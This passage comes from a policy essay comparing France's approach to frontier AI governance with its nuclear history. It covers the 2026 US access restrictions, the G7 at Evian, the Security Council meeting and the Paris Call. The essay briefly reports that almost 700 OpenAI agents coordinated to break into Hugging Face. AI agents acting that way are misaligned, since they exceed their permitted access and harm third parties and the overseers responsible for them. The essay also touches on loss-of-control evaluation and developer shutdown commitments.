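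As the AP described it, the order made no exception for allies. It treated a French researcher the same as a Chinese one, whereas the Diffusion Rule had put France among the favoured countries. The order also restricted access by nationality, which a company can't easily check for users who reach its models over the internet. This is presumably why Anthropic withdrew the models altogether.

The timing was awkward for Washington because leaders arrived in Evian for the G7 summit, hosted by France, three days after the withdrawal. The programme for Wednesday 17 June included a working lunch on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several smaller companies, including Mistral.

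After the lunch, Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognized that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist". When a reporter asked whether France and the other G7 countries had asked Trump to allow access to the models, Macron said he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, according to the AP report carried by KSAT. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products could be cut off suddenly.

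He also argued for sharing on the grounds that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. He said they should move forward together, starting with a "smooth government-to-government relationship" between their agencies on security and cybersecurity. In what the AP called an insurance policy, he also pledged that France would put more money into its own AI industry so that it would not fall behind if international cooperation broke down.

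Macron accepted that frontier AI might need restricting and that some governments should go without it, but complained that the Americans had kept access to themselves. He would have extended it to democracies, which would have put France in the upper tier along with Germany, Canada and Japan. In the AP's account, he claimed no special place for France and did not mention its nuclear weapons.

His warning about company values is weaker than it sounds. American suppliers lose foreign customers only if those customers have a comparable alternative, and in June 2026 most of the alternatives at the frontier were also American. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the AP that the democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. That would give customers an alternative, which Cohere would like to provide.

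### From Evian to December

The AP reported no sum for the extra French funding. In June Macron had promised that France would spend. On 3 December he also called for more public and private investment in AI across Europe, so that it could keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment to keep up* (2026). That appeal to others was a much weaker commitment than a French budget line.

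It is also hard to attribute either statement to the American order. France already had a national AI strategy, adopted in 2018, and in February 2025 Macron had announced €109 billion of mostly private investment. The European Commission had presented a package to build up European AI before Washington acted against Anthropic's models. The order gave French and European leaders a vivid example to cite for a policy they already had. Similarly, in 1966 the loss of Bull would have worried the government even if the CEA had got its computer.

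### What the two refusals have in common

In both cases, French leaders asked for access, backed a domestic substitute and kept cooperating with the Americans, all at the same time. Debré was bargaining with Fowler in the same months that the government was setting up CII, and Macron asked for access and promised money in the same remarks. France did not make cooperation conditional on getting access in either case.

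The biggest difference is that France kept control of the earlier American technology, including its tanker aircraft and the Stretch computer at Limeil. The Stretch continued to serve the bomb programme while Washington refused to license anything better. France could cope with that embargo by combining and reusing old machines, as Kissinger expected, but Anthropic's withdrawal left its French customers with nothing to reuse. Mistral's published models would restore something like the control France had then.

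France also had more to bargain with in 1966 than in 2026. Washington objected to how the CEA would use a computer, so France got one released by promising civilian use. The June 2026 order restricted access based on who the user was, so no French promise about use could have met the objection. Macron could only argue that France was on the same side.

Neither case shows what France would do about a negotiated regime, because the United States acted alone both times and invited nobody to help write the rules. France therefore had no seat of either kind to accept or refuse. Its two responses also differed in speed. The first spanned more than ten years of requests, subsidies and compromise in the 1960s and 1970s, while Macron's at Evian came five days after the event that prompted it.

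The two cases are also weak evidence about the effect of nuclear status, because France already had the bomb in both. Countries without it had similar worries in 2026. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a research institute in Brussels, told the AP that the order showed how Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position". In the 1960s, Britain's weapons laboratory could buy American computers, including a Stretch, but fear of IBM was still enough for the British government to help create a national computer company, ICL, in 1968. France might likewise have launched something like the Plan Calcul without any embargo.

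The Plan Calcul paid for ordinary business computers while the most demanding French users kept asking for American ones. If the new French AI funding follows the same pattern, it will give companies and ministries a respectable domestic model, but those who need the best one available will still have to wait for US permission to use it.

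## How French officials have compared AI with nuclear technology

The third premise of the inference is that France sees AI as comparable to nuclear technology. French officials have compared the two, but they could mean at least four things. They might see AI as a source of national power, as a danger that needs inspection like nuclear material, as an industry for the state to build like France's civil reactors, or as a technology that some states may hold and others may not. Only the last view would directly support a French demand to be among the states allowed to hold AI, and no French official appears to have expressed it in public.

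### The atom as a source of power

French ministers have compared AI with nuclear technology most explicitly when discussing power. On 8 March 2024, Sébastien Lecornu, then defence minister and later prime minister, spoke to students at the École polytechnique, a military engineering school near Paris. In his speech, *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (Lecornu, 2024), he predicted that AI would revolutionize how countries fight wars or, more importantly, avoid them, "comme l'atome en son temps" (as the atom did in its day).

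The minister then announced a defence AI agency, AMIAD, and compared it with the atomic energy commission, the CEA. He said de Gaulle had created the CEA in 1945 to start France's policy of deterrence, and that AMIAD would let France master AI as a sovereign power, "pour ne pas dépendre des autres puissances" (so as not to depend on other powers).

Lecornu's account of the history was loose. According to the CEA's *Nos avancées 2024-2025*, de Gaulle wanted a national body for the newly discovered nuclear energy and put the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in charge of its science. Joliot-Curie opposed atomic weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* dates the move towards a bomb to 1954, under Pierre Mendès France, and the CEA's military division to 1958. Lecornu cited the bomb rather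 than the CEA's work on reactors or medicine. His audience may partly explain the choice, since he had just praised former students who pioneered French deterrence, including Michel Carayol of the hydrogen-bomb team.

The claim that AI might prevent wars is harder to assess. Lecornu expected AI to improve weapons, military intelligence and the ministry's administration. Those improvements could help an army win, but Gallois described deterrence as requiring an attacker to foresee unacceptable damage, and Lecornu did not explain how AI would threaten such damage. His concern about dependence applies whether or not AI deters anyone, because an army that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it.

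He also said France could become one of the "trois grandes Nations incontournables" (three great nations that nobody could ignore) in AI. This was a claim about skill and rank, and he did not say that the three should have rights that others lacked.

AMIAD is a modest successor to the bomb programme. It began work on 1 May 2024, directly under the defence minister, and its first task is to equip the armed forces with AI tools, according to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*. Lecornu planned for 300 engineers and doctoral researchers and a classified supercomputer. Defence AI has an institutional link with nuclear weapons through the CEA's military division, which the ministère des Armées included in an October 2024 plan for defence AI supercomputers. Washington had refused this division a Control Data 6600 computer in the 1960s. AMIAD also works with private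 developers, and it signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral when it opened its research centre in 2025, according to ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI*.

Lecornu's successor, Catherine Vautrin, went further on 19 June 2026, two days after Macron's remarks at Evian, by designating defence AI an essential security interest of the nation. AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle : l'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* reports that her ministry called AI "un enjeu crucial de souveraineté et de puissance" (a crucial matter of sovereignty and power) and said it had to control and protect defence AI fully, from design to use in the field. The wording echoes the EU treaties, which let a government put its essential security interests ahead of single-market rules when it buys arms. French officials may therefore want independence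 from European partners as well as from Washington, at least for military AI.

In a November 2026 video, quoted in Ukrainian by Focus.ua's *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки*, Macron called Mistral one of the few companies in the world working on frontier models. He placed France and Canada next after the United States and China. This was generous to Mistral, since in June he had acknowledged that France lagged and promised to catch up within six to twelve months.

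Macron was ranking countries by their AI companies, which makes it hard to trace his view of AI to nuclear status. His list included Canada, a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, presumably because of the AI company Cohere. As Focus.ua reported it, the list did not include Britain, a recognized nuclear-weapon state.

### Audits, accidents and toys

French officials have said much more about the dangers of AI in 2026 than they did in 2024. In late August, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot called for a "discipline de l'IA" ("AI discipline") in a speech to business leaders at Roland-Garros in Paris. Under his proposal, developers would have their models evaluated before deployment and monitored afterwards, serious incidents would be reported, and states would share information, according to KultureGeek, a technology site drawing on Agence France-Presse.

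Barrot referred to the attack that July in which almost 700 of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He warned of a creature that might escape its creator. He also insisted he did not want to slow innovation, and complained that a few Chinese or American monopolies could take the profits from AI.

These four duties only loosely resemble the inspection of nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can measure quantities of material, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI evaluator must assess what a model can do and whether it stays under control, and there is no agreed unit for either.

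Nuclear safety is a better match for Barrot's proposal. France's safety authority reviews a reactor before it starts and inspects it for as long as it runs. An international convention adopted in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires its members to notify other countries of accidents that could spread radioactivity across borders. Neither arrangement requires a list of permitted and forbidden states. Barrot did not mention nuclear safety or nuclear weapons in the parts of the speech that AFP reported.

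In September a French diplomatic source told reporters that the UN Security Council needed to discuss "la menace existentielle que l'IA pourrait constituer pour l'humanité" (the existential threat that AI could pose to humanity), according to Boursorama (2026). *AI* (2024), a report by the government's advisers on the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, was far calmer. It has a chapter on "dedemonizing" the technology and rejects what it calls horror scenarios, arguing that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". The two positions are compatible, because the commission was discussing the systems of 2024 and the diplomat a possible future. Still, French officials now talk about AI in terms closer to those used for nuclear danger.

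Barrot gave his fullest explanation on 30 October in an essay for the journal *Le Grand Continent*, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He called the summer's events particularly serious "accidents" and wrote that it would be naive to think governments knew about all of them. He wrote that France had brought AI before the Council as a permanent member that then held the presidency, and because it judged the risk grave enough for the Council to act.

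The presidency of the Security Council matters more to this explanation than France's permanent seat. The presidency rotates every month, so an elected member with no nuclear weapons could have called the same meeting. A permanent seat lets France keep returning to the subject and veto a resolution it dislikes. Barrot's argument is therefore good evidence that France wants to help make the rules for AI, but weak evidence that it wants to be a recognized holder of the technology, because he based the argument on Council membership, which is separate from recognition under the NPT.

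On the same day, Barrot wrote on X that the risks of the newest models were no longer science fiction. He called for common rules and ways to make sure everyone followed them, as Elbalad News' *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي* reported in Arabic. This is the closest his public remarks on AI come to a call for inspection.

Macron made a more modest comparison in the November video, saying that AI should go through audits and certification before release, roughly as toys do. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that he had told the newspaper *Les Echos* on 9 November that companies would accept the principle of a "pré-audit" and a "pré-certification" before putting models in children's hands. This concern with children explains the comparison with toys. But he also called this the start of regulation for frontier AI, and included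 threats to national security among the dangers it should address.

Toy safety rules are very different from the NPT. The EU applies them to every toy on its market, whether the maker is French, American or Chinese, and a toy that meets them can be sold openly, which no government allows for plutonium. The EU also lets most toy makers assess their own products if they follow recognized standards, which would be a weak check on an AI model that could help someone attack a power grid. Macron probably meant only that it is normal to check a product before selling it.

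Pascal Lamy, a French former head of the World Trade Organization who was outside the government, said in October 2026 that AI was "un peu comme la bombe nucléaire" (a bit like the nuclear bomb). He was referring to its risks, and called for international agreements to verify that they were under control (LCP, *L'intelligence artificielle, c'est un peu comme la bombe nucléaire*, 2026). Because he saw no real reason for the United States and China to cooperate, he wanted security experts to start by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident and sharing reports of such incidents. He did not propose allowing some countries to have AI while forbidding it to others.

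### A world organization for AI

The AI commission handed its report to Macron on 13 March 2024, five days after Lecornu's speech. SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024) names the commission's chairs as Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission proposed a World AI Organization that would share research on how AI works and what it does, set binding standards for AI systems, and decide how to audit them. Governments, companies and civil society, including researchers and trade unions, would run it together.

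The commission did not model this body on nuclear institutions. It noted that others had drawn parallels with climate and energy, and judged them "insufficient: AI cannot conform to a previous model". It proposed starting with a coalition of like-minded countries, so the founders would write the first standards and countries that joined later would have to accept or renegotiate them. France would have a good chance of being one of the countries writing the rules. But the standards would apply to AI systems, and the commission did not suggest that only founding countries could build advanced ones.

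The commission also wanted companies that invest in computing power to offer 1% of it to developing countries, and it wanted an international fund of €500 million a year to pay for free AI services and independent research. These benefits resemble those in Article IV of the NPT, except that the commission did not ask developing countries to renounce anything in return.

Macron returned to the idea of a world body on 25 September 2026, in a speech at the Élysée before Pope Leo XIV. Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) quotes him asking for an "organisation internationale" and saying that the best models must not end up "entre quelques mains qui auraient à décider pour toute l'humanité" (in a few hands that would decide for all humanity). Libertatea's *Emmanuel Macron a cerut crearea unei organizații internaționale pentru reglementarea AI* reports that he wanted the organization to reconcile technical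 progress with justice and humanism.

Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the left-wing presidential candidate, praised Macron for supporting a world authority on AI. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, looked to other models. He suggested yearly meetings of leaders and experts, like those on climate change, and a French agency that would test AI before sale, as the medicines agency does with drugs. French politicians who want to control AI have several precedents to choose from, many of which have no equivalent of the nuclear-weapon states.

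### Building AI like reactors

In 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer launched the programme that made France more dependent on nuclear power for its electricity than any other large economy. The state-owned utility, EDF, ordered dozens of reactors in a few standard designs. In an AI equivalent, the government would choose a design, pay for the computing centres through a public company and guarantee that someone would use them.

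Lecornu made part of this comparison when he likened AMIAD to the CEA, but he was talking about a military agency and the origins of deterrence. The AI commission proposed a different role for the state. It asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, a €10 billion investment fund and a tax credit for training models. It also wanted the state to guarantee customers for new computing centres, which was its closest proposal to the reactor programme. Companies would still own and run most of the industry. France would support its AI developers much as the Plan Calcul supported computer makers, but would leave them more freedom.

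The commission called it an illusion that France could be self-sufficient in AI. The French reactor programme also relied on American technology at first. The manufacturer, Framatome, built the reactors under licence from Westinghouse and only later stopped needing the licence. A French official who took the programme as a model could therefore accept American chips at first. However, Nvidia sells finished chips and does not license French firms to make them, so using them would not help France learn to do without them.

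Macron also promoted French nuclear electricity to data-centre investors at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, using the slogan "plug, baby, plug". His argument was about power supply, and a country with hydroelectric dams could make the same one. However, French diplomats do use similar words for both industries. Dogansoy reported that France presented civil nuclear energy as a source of "souveraineté" and "résilience" at the NPT conference in April 2026.

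### Who may hold AI

No French president, minister or envoy appears to have said publicly that, as with nuclear weapons under the NPT, some states should have a right to frontier AI and others should go without it. The better-known statements contain no such claim, though an overlooked interview might.

At Evian, Macron said regulation should keep the most advanced models from falling "dans les mains de régimes autoritaires" (into the hands of authoritarian regimes), according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. He wanted "quelques démocraties" (a few democracies) to set common standards, which would leave out China, a recognized nuclear-weapon state. He also grouped authoritarian regimes with anyone who might threaten French cybersecurity, so he may have been thinking more of theft and misuse than of legal rights.

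Macron's September speech counts against the fourth comparison but does not rule it out. He complained that a few hands could decide for everyone, which makes him an unlikely advocate of a small club of holders. However, he may have had American companies in mind, and he could object to their dominance while wanting France in a somewhat larger group.

The fourth view does not follow from the other three. Lecornu could think AI was as important as the atom and still want every country to be free to develop it. Barrot could want inspections for every developer, including French ones. Officials could support public money for Mistral and still accept that Poland may fund a competitor. No government has proposed a treaty with tiers to them, so they have had little reason to discuss legal tiers, and their silence is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a treaty.

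Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement inspired by the NPT under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of a 2026 analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, describes his plan as a non-proliferation regime for AI. Although the plan draws on the NPT, a country's tier would depend on the quality of its laws, and France's past nuclear testing would not help it.

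### The case against the nuclear model

American executives compare AI with nuclear technology more freely than French ministers do. Digi24 reports that Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that Dario Amodei has compared powerful models to nuclear material that could be made into weapons. Sam Altman often cites the IAEA as a model for oversight, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, has done so too. Several specialists in nuclear policy, including Ian Stewart and Matt Korda, have argued against the comparison, according to an article published by CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade.

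One objection is that inspectors can weigh uranium and follow it from mine to reactor, whereas a model is a file that people can copy. In remarks published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in 2023 that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world while leaving very little trace, and that some powerful models were already widely available to the public. Inspectors could count chips instead, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. This works better for controlling the training of new models than the use of existing ones, because inspectors can't take back every copy of a model once a company such as Mistral has published its weights.

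A second objection is that governments designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas companies with strong commercial motives develop most AI, faster than public bodies can follow. The contrast is especially sharp in France, where the CEA was a state body from the start and Mistral is a private company. But private ownership alone does not prevent inspection. The IAEA inspects reactors owned by private Japanese utilities, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants. AI's speed of change and wide range of uses are more serious difficulties. For example, a rule suited to a virology model may make no sense for one that writes advertising.

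The analysis in *Foreign Affairs* also argues that AI has had no event like Hiroshima, where everyone could see what the bomb did. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and meant little to most people's daily lives, so they are unlikely to create lasting political pressure. Barrot is trying to use them to create it anyway. Even Hiroshima led to an agreement only slowly. The first American plan for international control of atomic energy failed within about two years of the bombing, and the NPT opened for signature 23 years after it.

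The nuclear regime may also have been less successful than it looks. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs partly because of the cost. Four states outside the recognized five still built the bomb. If pressure and cost were much of the reason others did not, a treaty copied for AI would achieve little unless powerful states were ready to enforce it.

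These objections do not apply equally to every part of the nuclear model. A government can adopt inspections without adopting tiers. The IAEA was founded in 1957, more than ten years before the NPT, and its statute does not divide members into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has inspections without tiers. A French minister could therefore support Altman's proposal for expert inspectors while rejecting Belfield's for restricted chips.

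An inspection body without legal tiers may still give some members more influence than others. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including France, Germany, Japan and Canada. A similar rule for AI might give France a seat among the rule-makers because of Mistral, a French AI company.

Who writes the rules also matters to countries with no such company. *La IA, un poder que exige un marco común*, an opinion article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, started from France's initiative at the Council and compared AI with atomic energy. It warned that safety rules written without regard to who takes part could produce a system that was technically safer but politically more unequal.

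If every country faced the same AI inspections, France would also face stricter inspections than it does under the nuclear regime. France chooses which civilian nuclear material the IAEA may inspect, but Mistral could not choose which of its frontier models the inspectors saw.

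## What France has signed, refused and convened on AI

French officials have not publicly claimed a right to frontier AI that other states would lack, but governments can also seek rights through the texts they sign and the meetings they call. France would be seeking a place among the states allowed to build frontier models if it backed a text that names those states, or that sets a test it expects to pass. It would be seeking a role in making the rules if its officials convened the talks or drafted the rules, which is easier to recognize. It would be opposing tiers if it pressed for the same rights and duties everywhere. A single act can fit more than one of these descriptions, or none.

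### The Paris summit of February 2025

Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Britain had started this series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a meeting about the dangers of the most capable models, and South Korea hosted the next one in Seoul. The French organizers put less emphasis on those dangers and added jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest to the agenda.

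About 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union, backed the closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted to make AI more accessible, narrow the digital divide between countries, avoid a concentrated market and coordinate better on international governance. The declaration was not binding, and no clause dealt with which states may build which AI systems.

The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

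France clearly wanted a role in making the rules, since it chose the agenda and hosted the talks. The declaration's wording on access and market concentration also comes closer to opposing tiers than anything else France has signed on AI. But this is weak evidence of France's view on tiers among states, because the signatories were worried about the market power of companies, and a government can want cheap AI for everyone and still want to restrict a few dangerous models. I see no sign in the declaration that France was seeking a place among the states allowed to have those models.

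### The call France did not sign

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for human control of the most advanced AI models in New York, where leaders were gathering for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) names the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa among them, along with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

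The leaders asked developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds, which they left undefined. Laurence points out in *L'IA va-t-elle trop vite ?* that they did not ask anyone to stop or even slow development.

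Stubb said his "personal preference" was for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the plan merely because it came under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the subject, because both groups are smaller and more focused than the UN.

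France was not on the list, and neither were the United States, China, Britain, Japan, India, Italy or Poland. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed "pour l'heure" (for now) and that Anne Le Hénanff, the minister responsible for AI, had not commented. It also warned against mistaking a missing signature for opposition. The French government does not appear to have published a reason since.

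Whatever the reason, France was not turning down a lower tier. The proposed thresholds apply to AI systems, so French and American models that crossed the same threshold would presumably lead to the same kind of meeting. A body like the IAEA would not need legal tiers either. The leaders also offered nobody special status as a holder of AI, so France can't have been holding out for a better status.

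Disagreement with the substance is an unlikely explanation. Barrot had asked in August for evaluation before deployment and for states to share information, and Macron called for an international organization on 25 September, four days after the launch. Bad relations with Finland are also an unlikely explanation, since Finland had joined France's forward deterrence only a week earlier.

France may have held back to protect its own plans. It was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject and was trying to set up a testing group in the G7. That motive would fit its nuclear record, since France often disliked nuclear rules that other governments had written. But this is a guess, and France had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023. It may also have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, whose agreement it needed for the G7 group, though Canada and Germany,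 also G7 members, signed. Without a French statement, the missing signature isn't evidence for or against any of the readings.

### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the Security Council presidency that month and used it to call a high-level meeting on the most advanced AI systems, with Barrot as chair. Lautier's *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse* reports that the Council had discussed AI six times before but had never held a high-level meeting on the most advanced systems. The speakers included the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and Clément Delangue, the French head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

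Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common ways to measure what models can do, rapid reporting of serious incidents, and secure channels between governments and laboratories. He insisted that the big decisions belonged to governments that answer to their citizens. Amodei, speaking by video, wanted agreements against using AI to design biological weapons and a way for countries to verify one another's compliance. He also proposed a limit on how fast models can improve themselves, based on Cold War arms treaties.

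Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, rejected any new structure for global governance and any curb on AI development. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to making countries choose a camp and praised Chinese open-source models. Ed Miliband, speaking for Britain, promised to promote common principles during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Council adopted no text, and Lautier thinks nobody really expected one.

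France's aims are clearer from its choice of the UN Security Council than from anything the speakers achieved there. France has a veto in the Council and could block any binding rule on AI, whereas it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly. Stubb and Støre had proposed an institution not yet designed, in which France's rank would be open to negotiation. Barrot later wrote that France had acted as a permanent member. Going to the Council is the clearest French attempt so far to put AI before a body in which France already has a privileged seat.

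The privilege concerns making rules, though, and France did not ask the Council to decide who may build frontier models. A veto can only block rules, and Kratsios's answer meant that the United States was unlikely to vote for a Council regime soon.

Fu's answer came closer to an objection to tiers than anything France is known to have said that day. Macron suggested at Evian that a few democracies should set the standards, and Fu might have had that kind of camp in mind. But China also has a commercial reason to object to camps, because they could shut its models out of foreign markets.

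Amodei's speed limit could also have been awkward for France. Washington and Moscow alone negotiated most of the Cold War treaties limiting nuclear arsenals, and Macron had complained in March that Europeans had to live with rules made by others. Two days after the meeting, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China that does not include France.

### A testing group for the G7

France also held the G7 presidency in 2026 and tried to use it to create a high-level group whose members would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Le Hénanff told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win support for the group. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico Europe, reports that, by her account, the United States would not join a statement with the other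 six members and asked to wait for its own assessment.

An anonymous White House official called the plan vague and worried that it could create needless bureaucracy. The official pointed to the administration's own Super Intelligence Force, which was meant to bring government and industry together. The two accounts differ on how firmly Washington had rejected the plan, but not on the result. After a virtual meeting of technology ministers on 20 October, France published only a summary in its own name, which mentioned closer coordination and a separate high-level group as options.

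This proposal, in which France again asked for a part in oversight, is the closest of the French proposals to a tiered arrangement. Seven governments would test models and see incident reports that other countries might not. Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada would be included on the same terms as France, but China and India would be excluded. The tiers would apply only to information, so countries outside the group could still train whatever models they liked.

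Le Hénanff said France would return to the talks in December. Until then, it would promote the idea in Europe through INESIA, the national institute that evaluates AI models, and Inria, the research institute the government founded alongside the Plan Calcul. As in earlier disputes with Washington, France developed its own capabilities while continuing to press its request.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

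On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together a larger and more mixed group of about 50 people, in Paris and online. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary, the UN and the OECD, and the heads of seven AI companies. It presents the meeting as a continuation of the one at Evian in June.

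The participants produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which was open to further signatures from the start. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society bodies, including the research institute Ifri. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, so every foreign leader on the Élysée's list had signed.

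The Dutch list has nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. It lacks Sakana AI, a Japanese firm that attended and was on the Canadian list, and neither government explains the difference.

The United States attended but did not sign. Macron nevertheless wrote that evening that he had obtained "des engagements de tous" (commitments from everyone), in a post reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). China was not listed as a participant and did not sign. Google and Meta had not signed either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Germany, which had backed the earlier Finnish-led call, did not sign, although the German company Black Forest Labs did.

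### Three commitments

The signatories first promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and tests, especially for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. A ministry in a country without its own evaluators could then at least compare models on the same terms.

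Their second commitment concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Governments recognize that the law must make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

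Under the last commitment, companies and governments are to warn one another of serious incidents and agree on how to classify them. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. On institutions, the signatories say only that they see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Mistral seems to have come out of this fairly well. Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is easiest when its weights are public, but they want to preserve the benefits of publishing weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have forbidden publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. The duty to be able to shut models down covers only operations within the developer's control, so Mistral would not have to recall copies that its customers run themselves.

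The shutdown promise also partly fits the French idea of independence of decision. Each developer keeps the power to shut down its own models, and no foreign inspector or council gets that power, unlike in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But an American company can still cut off its French customers, and nothing in the Call stops Washington from ordering it to, as it did in June.

### Whether the Call sorts states

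The Paris Call gives different duties to policymakers, researchers and developers, but the same duties to every state. The governments of Sierra Leone and France make the same promises, though only France has a frontier developer to supervise. The signatories name no computing threshold, date or list of countries that may train large models. They want developers to meet standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, so each government keeps its own regulator.

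The only passage of the Call that treats countries differently favours those with less access to evaluations. The signatories want evaluation methods and results to be more accessible to countries in different regions. They do not ask those countries to give up anything in return, whereas non-nuclear states must do so under the NPT.

France was free to choose the guests and the starting draft, and it produced a text with no upper tier. This falls short of opposition to tiers, because nobody in Paris had been offered a two-tier treaty to reject. But a government that badly wanted a place in the upper tier might have used the text to support a later claim to one, for instance by mentioning the special responsibilities of states that host frontier developers. France did gain the position of host and convener, with its capital's name in the title.

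### Borrowing from the call it had not signed

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the earlier efforts it builds on, including the Evian meeting, the Security Council session and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which France had not signed. It does not mention the Paris summit of February 2025. France's focus had probably shifted, since that summit dealt more with opportunity than danger, and Barrot and Macron had spent the autumn talking about danger.

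Citing the Finnish-led call suggests that France had no deep objection to it, though citing a text is a weaker commitment than signing it. The Paris text is also softer in two places. Stubb and his co-signatories wanted mandatory tests before deployment and a possible UN institution to verify them. In the Paris text, developers agree only to support evaluation where they find it appropriate, and the institution is replaced by a mechanism that might help. Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments and would presumably have resisted stronger wording.

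Verification was disputed. The Canadian version says that the discussions showed an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The versions from the Élysée and the Dutch government add "verification" to that list. None of the three commitments includes a way to verify anything, so the extra word has no practical effect for now.

The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, liked the content but said that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

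These critics are right about enforcement, since a company that broke its promise would risk only embarrassment and perhaps questions at the next meeting. But the Call may be useful if governments later write its standards into law, and a public repository would make it harder for a company to be vague about its own model's risks.

Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and wanted to take the subject to the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered Japan's institute and stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. France will therefore compete with countries that signed its text to lead the rule-making. Its G7 presidency ends at the end of the year, and Britain's G20 presidency then begins.

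### The San Francisco Declaration

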